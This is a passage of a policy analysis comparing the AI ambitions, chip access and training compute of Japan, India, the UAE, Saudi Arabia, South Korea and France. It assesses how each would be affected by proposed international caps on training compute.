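Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025. The Act makes the prime minister head of a new AI headquarters that includes the whole cabinet. It also requires a national AI plan, which the government adopted that December. The plan's stated aim is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI.

The Act does not require developers to seek approval for any model. It requires companies to cooperate with government measures, but sets no fines or other penalties for those that do not. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give the company advice or guidance. Japanese companies usually follow official guidance because they deal with the same ministries on many other matters and do not want bad publicity, but an American developer with a small office in Tokyo has less reason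 to do so.

Japan came close to a stricter law. In February 2024 a working group in the governing Liberal Democratic Party drafted a bill under which the government would have designated developers of the most powerful models and required them to test those models for dangerous abilities, with outside help where the risks were high, and to report to the government. Developers that did not comply would have faced penalties. The law would have applied mainly to American companies, since no Japanese developer was near the frontier.

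The government chose the softer approach after a year of consultation, probably to keep the American companies happy. OpenAI had opened its first Asian office in Tokyo in April 2024, and Microsoft had just promised $2.9 billion for Japanese data centres. A government that promotes Japan as the friendliest place to build AI would not want to be the first in Asia to threaten such companies with penalties. Fear of lock-in explains the choice poorly, as it does France's position in 2023, because the bill would not have stopped anyone from catching up.

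### The Hiroshima Process

Japan has done more than most countries to write international rules for frontier AI developers, but only voluntary ones. As chair of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, it used the May 2023 summit in Hiroshima to start talks on generative AI. That October, the G7 leaders endorsed a code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced AI systems.

The code's eleven points include that developers should look for dangerous capabilities before and after release, let outsiders test their systems, publish what the systems can and cannot do, and protect the weights against theft. The code also says that organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that pose substantial risks to safety, security or human rights. Each developer judges for itself what counts as a substantial risk, so in practice the code does not stop anyone from developing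 or deploying a model, although that sentence would forbid some models altogether if taken literally.

The main addition since then is a reporting system that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, launched in February 2025. Developers answer a common set of questions about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers, but no one checks whether they are true. The first participants included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three companies that are now Noetra investors: NEC, SoftBank and Preferred Networks.

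France, Germany and Italy pointed to the Hiroshima principles in their joint paper of November 2023. The Hiroshima process gave governments that disliked binding rules an alternative to offer. It also persuaded frontier developers to describe their safety practices in a comparable form, which few had done before. Japan's record fits both purposes, since it promoted the code abroad and adopted a law without penalties at home.

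### Different reasons for wanting a national model

India presents its program as a way to widen access to AI. PIB argues that AI "should not remain limited to a few companies, institutions, or countries", and gives the examples of farmers planning what to sow, patients far from a specialist and people who cannot read. Bhashini, the state's translation service, handles more than 36 languages, many of which offer foreign developers little profit. PIB calls the overall strategy "AI diffusion", meaning that India expects to gain most by spreading AI through the whole economy.

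Japan's METI wants AI to make up for a shrinking workforce and keep manufacturers competitive, without giving the manufacturers' production data to foreigners. Hironobu Tamba, Noetra's chief executive, told a press event covered by Asia Times that a production line controlled by a foreign model could stop if a change in foreign law suddenly restricted the model's use.

Neither set of reasons requires a frontier model. A translation service for rural clinics needs good data in Bhojpuri or Santali much more than the largest possible training run. A factory needs a reliable model that stays available. In the sum from the second section, both governments seem to place a fairly low value on *V*, a frontier model of their own, and a high value on *a*, secure access to good models. Such states would probably be open to a cap if it came with a supply of models they could trust.

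Noetra's future site, however, could support a large training run. Its 27,500 Rubin chips would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in four months under the assumptions used for South Korea's project, even if they were no faster than Mistral's older chips. That is half of what Grok 4 used, and it would come three years later. Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* describes METI's aim as catching up with the United States and China in AI that controls robots. Officials seeking a trillion yen have reason to state ambitious aims, so their technical target of first matching existing open models is a better guide to what they expect.

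A common cap at the level of today's best models would therefore leave Japan's plan intact. It might even help, because Noetra has to keep up with a global standard that METI revises every year, and that standard would rise much more slowly if everyone else had to stop at the present level. But a cap as low as the 10²⁴ FLOP in the 2025 draft treaty would rule out both Noetra's later models and BharatGen's trillion-parameter one. Japan could also repeat Cédric O's complaint about compute thresholds, since a model that learns how objects move from millions of hours of video may need as much compute as one that can plan a cyberattack.

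A freeze would hurt India more than any other kind of limit, because France could go on building trillion-parameter models while India would be held to the size of Sarvam's. India has refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on similar grounds, and PIB's language about a few countries monopolising AI would fit well with a refusal to accept a freeze. But India could object to an unequal rule without intending to race anyone, so its opposition to a freeze would be weak evidence that it wants to reach the frontier. Its response to a common cap that guaranteed access to the strongest permitted models would be much more informative.

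## The UAE and Saudi Arabia: American chips bought with energy and capital

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have cheap energy and some of the world's richest state funds. But they make no AI chips, and since 2023 they have needed the US government's permission to import the best ones. They get this permission by investing in the United States, giving up some Chinese technology and letting American companies use much of the computing capacity they build.

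### How the exchange works

The Gulf state first offers land, electricity and money. Chatham House considers cheap fossil-fuel energy the Gulf's main competitive advantage and thinks it plausible that energy will be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030. The Gulf state and the US government then agree on a framework for investment and security, and the US Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), licenses chips to named companies. A state-backed company builds the data centre. American firms supply the equipment, often run the site and take most of the capacity, while local ministries and developers get a share.

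Under the UAE's agreement, which dates from President Trump's visit in May 2025, the national AI company G42 would build and operate a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes the computing power as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are giant cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Press reports at the time described a draft under which the UAE could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42.

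In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The White House also announced that the UAE would finance American data centres at least as large as its own.

The United States has its own reasons for wanting the deal. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) argues that the side with the most computing power will lead in AI, so the United States must build abroad as well as at home to stay ahead of China. On that view, the Gulf sites are part of the expansion of American computing power, even though Gulf governments describe them as national projects.

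### G42 and the price of a licence

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. The company used to work with Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, and held shares in ByteDance, which owns TikTok. American officials feared that chips sold to G42 would help China. By early 2024, G42 had promised to remove its Chinese hardware, and its investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings. Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement backed by the American and Emirati governments.

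Microsoft shipped chips to the UAE before G42 received its own large licence. Microsoft says it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips there under licences from the Biden administration. In September 2025 it received permission to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. G42 had given up its Chinese partners more than a year earlier.

G42 received its licence on 19 November 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). G42 and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS would monitor. The statement does not list these requirements, and the Middle East Institute recommended making them public.

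In July 2026 the United States eased its export rules much further for the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets UAE government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 import advanced AI chips without a licence. The exemption also covers eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence, although BIS promised to look favourably on applications involving MGX, the state fund that also invests in French data centres. Sellers cannot avoid the licence requirement by shipping through an approved middleman. In *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) advise companies to check that the final recipient and every end user are on the approved list.

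Under the rule, the approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS approves them again. The rule does not define what becoming American would require. G42 is the centrepiece of the UAE's sovereign AI program, yet it may have to become American to keep its chip supply. Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors.

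The July rule eased exports of military equipment and satellites as well as chips. BIS justified it by citing the UAE's military help against Iran and its investments in the United States, which BIS put at more than $1 trillion. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also connects the decision to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States got in return. It may have been the investment and wartime support that the UAE had already provided. If so, the UAE won better access to chips through a much wider relationship than any AI treaty would cover.

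### Stargate UAE and the war with Iran

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster. Reuters puts its cost at $30 billion. G42's partners include OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the cluster would be big enough to connect every government agency and commercial institution in the UAE to the world's most advanced models. The U.S. Department of Commerce stressed foreign customers, since nearly half of humanity lives within 3,200 kilometres of the UAE. Both descriptions concern running models for users, which a data centre can do whether or not anybody trains larger models.

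*UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December 2026 that the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. The buildings were not yet in service. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* describes the site as entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and equipment. The 200 megawatts are 4 per cent of the campus's planned capacity.

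The other 96 per cent may look very different from the original plan. A war pitting Iran against the United States and Israel began in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had already been an Iranian target.

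Reuters' sources expected the first phase to go ahead with added protection. They thought the remaining capacity would be spread around the country instead of filling one 26-square-kilometre campus. Officials were considering underground halls, air defences and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the details.

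Spreading the campus out would make it safer but less suitable for very large training runs. The change would have much less effect on running models for users. The redesign could therefore push the UAE further towards running other people's models, although companies can link several sites for training at extra cost.

Electricity may also become a constraint. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

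### Humain

Saudi Arabia started later, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain in May 2025 under the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's main state fund. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Qualcomm, Cisco, Microsoft, Adobe and xAI among Humain's partners and reports that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public. The state oil company, Aramco, owns 49 per cent of Humain, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

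Humain's announcements are far larger than its known deliveries. In May 2025 it ordered 18,000 GB300 chips from Nvidia as a first instalment. That November it announced plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, in Saudi Arabia and the United States, and a 500-megawatt data centre for xAI. The licence it received the same week covered 35,000 chips, about 6 per cent of that total. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, puts Humain's plans at more than 6 gigawatts and reports that the company says it is on schedule despite the war. It also reports that Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors. At Stargate UAE's price per gigawatt, 6 gigawatts would cost $180 billion.

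The next planned step, which Humain and Nvidia announced in October 2026, is a much smaller expansion of up to 84 megawatts. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives the company's estimate of about 27,000 chips, with the first deployments due in the last quarter of 2026 and newer chips in 2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts are for an unnamed American customer, which leaves 34 megawatts, or around 11,000 chips, for everybody else. Another foreign company, the Amsterdam-based cloud provider Nebius, is the first customer for Humain's planned giant campus at Neom, on the Red Sea, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

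Some Humain capacity is already running. AMD, Cisco and Humain announced in August 2026 that systems using AMD's MI355X chips were live and serving customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad (TradeArabia, *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026).

In November 2026 a Saudi state infrastructure fund agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. Nexithon Technologies breaks this down into $293 million for chips that would use about 25 megawatts and $373 million for grid connections that could serve a gigawatt, 40 times as much. Nexithon reads this as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips. Another, simpler explanation is that substations take years to build and last for decades, whereas chips go out of date quickly, so it makes sense to build the grid connections first and buy the chips when there are customers and licences for them.

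| Stage | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW campus, including the 1 GW Stargate UAE (May 2025) | more than 6 GW (September 2026) |
| Licensed | 35,000 GB300 equivalents for G42 (November 2025); no licence needed for G42, the government and eight US companies (from July 2026) | 35,000 GB300 equivalents for Humain (November 2025) |
| Chips delivered | 21,500 A100 equivalents for Microsoft under Biden-era licences; no public figure for Stargate UAE | AMD systems of undisclosed size (by August 2026) |
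| Built or financed | buildings for 200 MW complete (December 2026) | loans agreed for 25 MW of chips and up to 1 GW of grid connections (November 2026) |
| Running | Microsoft's and other cloud sites; Stargate UAE still in commissioning (December 2026) | the AMD systems (August 2026) |

Humain's figures imply about 3 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would power around 64,000 chips. G42's 2025 licence covered a little over half that number, so filling the rest of the site required its American partners' chips or the looser rules of July 2026.

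### Falcon, K2 and ALLaM

The UAE was once closer to the frontier than any of the six is today, at least in training compute. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research institute in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B. TII trained the 180-billion-parameter model from scratch on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 A100 chips in Amazon's cloud. Training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, the best model of the time. By comparison, training Grok 4 took around 30 times as much compute as training Mistral's Large 4.

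Falcon 180B led the open leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, but TII did not try to keep building models that large. The largest Falcon 3 model, from December 2024, has 10 billion parameters, and the largest Falcon-H1, from May 2025, has 34 billion. Building smaller models was a reasonable choice because they are cheap to run and useful on ordinary machines. It is also what one would expect if the UAE government had decided to get its frontier models from the United States.

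K2 comes from MBZUAI, an AI university in Abu Dhabi that works with G42. K2-Think, released in September 2025, has 32 billion parameters and builds on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. MBZUAI advertised it as matching much larger models. Researchers at ETH Zurich retested it and found that about half the problems in one of the maths benchmarks had been in its training data. In their comparison, it did no better than other open models of similar size.

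K2-Think appeared four months after the UAE had agreed to cut its AI ties with China. The agreement seems to have covered companies and equipment more than published weights such as Qwen's, which anyone can use without dealing with Alibaba. CNAS still counted the UAE among the countries using Qwen in mid-2026. But MBZUAI has trained a 70-billion-parameter model, K2-V2, from scratch on 12 trillion tokens, and in January 2026 it released a new K2-Think based on it. Training K2-V2 took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only slightly more than Falcon 180B took in 2023.

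A shortage of chips is no longer enough to explain why Emirati models are small. Under the assumptions used for the other countries, 35,000 GB300s could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in four months, 60 times the compute of K2-V2. But G42 would have to give up paying customers for those months, and the UAE would need enough experienced researchers to use the chips well. The July rule may be another obstacle, because it does not name TII or MBZUAI, the makers of Falcon and K2, and it excludes state-owned companies and organisations that depend on government grants or contracts. Unless BIS treats TII and MBZUAI as government agencies, they would have to apply for approval, even though Meta and Apple do not.

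ALLaM is the main Saudi model. The Saudi Data and AI Authority developed it for Arabic and English before Humain took over its commercial use. The original 2024 family included 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter models built on Meta's Llama 2, and a second 7-billion-parameter model trained from scratch. In August 2025 Humain launched a 34-billion-parameter version in its chatbot, Humain Chat. Independent comparisons with the leading general models are scarce, but ALLaM's size and purpose suggest a useful regional product rather than an attempt to reach the frontier.

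### Who controls the capacity

Several parties could stop a Gulf data centre from working. The host government controls the land and the electricity. The American operators can shut down their own services, and a company such as OpenAI can withdraw its model. The US government can also intervene. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* (2026) reports that the government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model in 2026. Iran has shown that it can damage a site from outside.

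Washington's hold over chips that have already arrived is weaker. Nvidia denies that its chips contain a remote off switch, so G42 could probably keep using the ones it owns after losing its approval. But Washington can still make the UAE fall behind by withholding the next generation of chips, because frontier training compute has grown fivefold each year and an old cluster soon stops being competitive.

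The UAE has leverage. Chatham House calls it "a valued partner, not a vassal state" because it used its capital and energy to win substantial concessions. Chatham House also warns that a junior partner has little room for manoeuvre if the superpower's priorities change. Events since 2025 support both judgments. The UAE became the first Arab country to receive this level of export treatment (Ata, 2026, *Major US boost for UAE*), but BIS approved the country's leading AI company for only about nine months.

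Saudi Arabia got nothing from the July rule, so Humain still depends on licences, but the kingdom has also given up less. Humain has promised not to buy from Huawei, but Aramco announced in early 2025 that it was running the Chinese model DeepSeek in its Dammam data centre, and Alibaba has a cloud joint venture in the kingdom. A draft Saudi law of April 2025 would offer foreign governments and companies a form of legal control by letting them keep data in Saudi data centres under their own countries' laws.

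The two states own mainly buildings, power, some chips and their own small models. Those would keep basic services in Arabic running in a crisis, but the strongest models in their data centres would still belong to American companies.

### What they have signed

Both governments have joined two international statements on AI risk, neither of which limits what anyone may build. They signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in Britain in November 2023, recognising that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic" harm. In May 2024 they joined a ministerial statement in Seoul, committing to work with others to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe.

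At the same Seoul summit, G42 and TII made a more specific commitment by joining Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and other companies in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each company promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. In February 2025 G42 published a framework covering biological threats and offensive hacking. The commitments are voluntary, each company sets its own thresholds, and none of G42's models is likely to come near them. Still, G42 has accepted in principle that some models should not be built, which the Gulf governments have not done.

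At home, the two governments prefer voluntary principles, and neither has a law that imposes duties based on training compute. Omar Al Olama, the UAE's AI minister, often tells audiences about the Ottoman Empire's long restrictions on the printing press, which he blames for the Middle East's decline. His story expresses a fear of falling behind, but it is about a region that held itself back while others went ahead, which would not happen under a common cap.

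Neither government appears to have said publicly whether it would accept a binding cap or a freeze. The silence could mean that they have given the question little thought. After a June 2026 workshop on middle powers and emerging economies in general, Stanford FSI reported that debates about AI sovereignty are mostly about dependence and access and rarely focus on catastrophic risk. Another possible reason for the silence is that Gulf governments tend to settle sensitive matters with Washington in private.

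### Investors or clients?

A state that spends tens of billions on data centres needs customers for them, so it might oppose limits on frontier AI. How strongly it should object depends on the limit. If a rule only stopped larger training runs, Stargate UAE could still run today's models for hospitals, banks and ministries across the region. Humain could also run today's models for its American tenant, unless that tenant wants the chips for training. A ban on deploying strong models would do far more damage. So would a training cap that convinced investors AI would stop improving, because much of the planned capacity depends on demand for models that do not exist yet.

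The Gulf states also own stakes in frontier AI companies. MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and Humain put $3 billion into xAI in early 2026. A freeze would protect these companies from competitors but stop the progress that their valuations assume. In the terms of the second section, Abu Dhabi has a stake in both the follower's sum and the leader's, which includes *g* for further progress and *L* for the lead. It could easily oppose a cap even if it had no hope that Falcon or K2 would catch up, so Gulf opposition would be poor evidence for the lock-in argument.

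The alternative is that states dependent on American licences will do what Washington wants. The best evidence is their response to American export controls, a kind of cap that binds other countries and preserves the leader's advantage. If fear of lock-in dominated Gulf policy, the Gulf states should have resisted these controls. But rather than turn to Chinese chips, which were slower but free of American conditions, the UAE dropped its Chinese partners, accepted monitoring and bargained for a larger allowance. Saudi Arabia took the same route with fewer concessions.

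This shows that both states value *a*, access to the best chips and models, enough to accept restrictions in return, but not that they would accept a rule from which they could not buy an exemption. They could expect the export controls to loosen under a friendlier administration or in return for a larger investment, as happened with the UAE. A treaty that no single government could waive would take away the method that has worked for them.

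The two states' signatures from 2023 and 2024 are consistent with following Washington, because the Biden administration supported both texts. But most of the governments at those summits also signed, so this is weak evidence. Since then, the two states' interests as investors in AI and as buyers of American chips have mostly coincided. In September 2025 an American official told the United Nations that his government rejected centralised international control of AI. A Gulf state that campaigned for a cap would have annoyed its chip supplier and hurt its own investments.

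The two predictions would differ if an American government proposed a cap, because the Gulf states would lobby against it if they acted as investors but sign it if they acted as clients. They would probably sign, at least in public, because they depend on American chips and BIS could make the cap a condition of G42's next approval or Humain's next licence. Inspections would also be less of a change for the UAE and Saudi Arabia than for India, because G42 and Humain already report to a foreign government on how they use their chips. But the UAE in particular has never made a concession to the United States without getting something in return, and it would probably ask for a guaranteed share of the computing power and models the cap still allowed.

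## How far behind the six are, and which models a cap would stop

How much a cap would constrain each of the six depends on how much compute its developers have used and plan to use, not on how good their models are. Ranking the six by model quality gives a different order than ranking them by compute.

### The order by capability

Artificial Analysis' index is the most useful public measure, but no single version of it covers all six states. The table uses version 4.1.1, from August 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led at that time, with a score of 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A dash marks a model with no known score on that version, and the compute figures are estimates.

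| Rank | State | Best home-trained model | Score (leader: 63) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | France | Large 4 (October 2026) | – | 0.9–1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2= | South Korea | Motif 3 (July 2026) | 47 | around 10²⁴ |
| 2= | UAE | K2 Horizon (September 2026) | – | 2–5 × 10²⁴ |
| 4 | India | Sarvam 105B (2026) | – | 7 × 10²³ |
| 5 | Japan | PLaMo-100B (2024) | – | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 | Saudi Arabia | ALLaM 7B (2024) | – | 2 × 10²³ |

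South Korea would have ranked first in August. Kim (2026), in *AAII*, reports that Motif 3 and Upstage's newer Solar Pro 4, with 42 points, were the two highest-scoring models from outside the United States and China. Artificial Analysis called the country a solid third in the world. In October Mistral released the preview of Large 4, which outscored every other model from outside the United States and China on the version of the index then in use. South Korea still has more model developers than France.

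The UAE's place is less certain. K2 Horizon comes from the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM) at MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi university behind the earlier K2 models. It is far larger than they were, with 375 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion for any given piece of text. IFM's model card, *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8*, compares it with other models on ten measures grouped in the index's own categories. K2 Horizon is behind GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that scored 53 in August, on nine of the ten. It beats Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra on nine and ties on the other. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, also puts Motif 3 comfortably ahead of Nemotron 3 Ultra. K2 Horizon and Motif 3 therefore probably both fall between Nemotron 3 Ultra and GLM-5.2, a range too narrow to show which of the two is ahead.

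Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B* gives the model 31 points but does not say which version of the index it used. If it used version 5.0, on which Large 4 has 26, the UAE should rank above France. The score more likely comes from an earlier version, because K2 Horizon was already out when Large 4's preview took the lead.

India, Japan and Saudi Arabia are clearly further behind, though their order is partly guesswork. India's Sarvam says its 105-billion-parameter model comes close to frontier models on several tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the model in April and found that it tended to guess when it should have declined to answer, and so gave many false answers relative to its correct ones. Japan's PLaMo-100B took more compute than Sarvam's model but is two years older, and developers have since learned to do more with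 the same compute. Saudi Arabia is last because ALLaM 7B is the only Saudi model known to have been trained from scratch.

### Why 26 can beat 47

The same model can get very different scores on different versions of the index. Mistral Small 4, a model from March 2026, scored 27 in the spring and scores 4 now because Artificial Analysis replaced the tests with harder ones. Large 4 scored higher than Motif 3 on the same tests, but comparing Large 4's 26 with Motif 3's 47, which come from different versions of the index, would make France look far behind South Korea. Scores also rose slightly with version 4.1.1, a smaller update that mainly replaced the models that grade the answers.

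There may never be a single version that covers all six, because older models often are not rescored. Raschka (2026) keeps a gallery of open models and found 87 of them on Artificial Analysis' site in early November, but only 15 had a total on version 5.0. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* page lists no score for Sarvam 105B on the current version.

The current version gives equal weight to four categories: office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Raschka breaks down Large 4's result as 40.6 for office work, 31.7 for general knowledge, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. The coding figure is low even though Mistral reported a score of 41 per cent for Large 4 on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Terminal-Bench supplies only two-fifths of the coding mark. The rest comes from FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model can change the code of real software projects and gives no credit if the change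 fails any essential check. If Artificial Analysis' Terminal-Bench result was close to Mistral's, Large 4 can have scored only about 4 per cent on FrontierCode.

The tests are mostly in English, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* puts Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and Korean in a separate index. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to whether a model suits an Indian clinic or a Saudi ministry, though it measures distance from the frontier fairly well.

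### Compute from a model's size and data

The rule used earlier for Mistral's first model, six operations per parameter for each token, can be written as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Models like K2 Horizon use only some of their parameters for each token, so N counts only those active parameters.

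France is missing from the next table because Mistral has not published how much data it used. Each of the other five states has at least one model for which the developer has published both figures, though it is not always the state's best model.

| State | Model | N (billion) | D (trillion) | C (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | K2-V2 | 70 | 12 | 5.0 × 10²⁴ |
| South Korea | A.X K1 | 33 | 10 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
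| Japan | PLaMo-100B | 100 | 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| India | Sarvam 105B | 10.3 | 12 | 7.4 × 10²³ |
| Saudi Arabia | ALLaM 7B | 7 | 5.2 | 2.2 × 10²³ |

These figures leave out post-training and depend on how one counts active parameters. *K2-Horizon-375B*, from the developers of vLLM (a program for running models), gives K2 Horizon 26.67 billion active parameters, which would raise any estimate for that model by 16 per cent.

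Where a developer has not disclosed D, we can still use the formula to calculate how much data a model would need to reach a given compute threshold. Motif 3 uses about 13.2 billion parameters at a time, according to Kim, so it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP after 12.6 trillion tokens. That is a normal amount of data for a model of this kind, which is why the ranking puts it at around 10²⁴. It would need more than 120 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵, so it is almost certainly below it. K2 Horizon would have used between 2 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP if it was trained on 12 to 36 trillion tokens.

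Large 4 is harder to place relative to the European line of 10²⁵ FLOP. It uses 49 billion parameters at a time, so its training would cross the line after 34 trillion tokens. The earlier estimate from its chips and training time, 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would imply 58 trillion tokens. That is a lot of data, and Mistral may instead have used the chips less efficiently than assumed, or spent much of the two months on post-training. If it used 30 trillion tokens, pre-training took about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and only the post-training would push the model over the line.

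### Compute from a state's chips

For a model that nobody has trained yet, one has to start from the hardware:

C = number of chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

Each team that survived the second round of South Korea's contest received 1,000 chips. Suppose they were Nvidia's B200, which can perform about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, the usual setting for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so 35 per cent of the maximum is a reasonable assumption. A run of 120 days lasts 1.04 × 10⁷ seconds. The result is

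1,000 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 1.04 × 10⁷ ≈ 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

South Korea's frontier project is supposed to have 10,000 chips of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation. Nvidia's specification lists about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second for each at the same precision:

10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 1.04 × 10⁷ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is 18 times the compute a contestant could use, and more than 70 times what SK Telecom used to pre-train A.X K1. It is higher than the earlier estimate of 9 × 10²⁵, which assumed that the new chips were no faster than Mistral's. At 8-bit precision, which some developers now use for much of their training, the specified speed is more than four times higher. The project could then come close to the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, though developers rarely get the full benefit of lower precision.

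These are upper limits on what a state could do with its chips. Sarvam had 4,096 H100s for six months, which by the same method could have supplied about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to pre-train its 105-billion-parameter model 30 times. Experiments, failed runs, a second model and post-training would explain part of the difference, and some of the chips may have arrived late or stood idle. The Gulf states show even more clearly why countries shouldn't be ranked by their chip purchases. G42 and Humain received American licences for the same number of chips in November 2025, but the UAE has K2 Horizon and Saudi Arabia has nothing comparable. SemiAnalysis points out that in South Korea, two start-ups with models less than half the size beat the teams backed by large conglomerates.

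### Three reporting thresholds and a ban

The European Union's extra duties begin at 10²⁵ FLOP, and South Korea's begin at 10²⁶, as do those in California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier model safety. All three are reporting thresholds. Of the models the six states have trained, only Large 4 is likely to have crossed even the EU's threshold. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* uses California's threshold to decide whether a country hosts a frontier developer. It treats France as borderline but excludes it because Mistral's estimated compute is too low.

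South Korea's planned cluster would cross 10²⁶ FLOP after about 83 days.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is far below any of these levels and a tenth of the level at which the European Union requires extra paperwork. One of the South Korean contestants would reach the cap after 15 days of training on 1,000 B200s, and the planned cluster would reach it after about 20 hours. The cap would prohibit repeating the training runs for A.X K1, K2-V2 or PLaMo-100B.

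Even below the cap, a developer would need approval from the coalition's authorities for any run above 10²² FLOP. India could still train a model like Sarvam 105B, and Saudi Arabia one like ALLaM 7B, but only with that approval. Under the draft, the council would start with only the United States and China and might later admit states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development. South Korea and Japan could claim such leverage because chipmakers depend on their memory and materials. The other four would find it harder to make that case.

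The rules on hardware would be just as strict. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Measured by speed, that is seven B200s, so a university with one standard server, which holds eight, would have to move it into a monitored site. The coalition would search for existing chips through purchase records, electricity use, inspections, whistleblowers and spies, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that could detect whether a chip was training a new model or running an old one.

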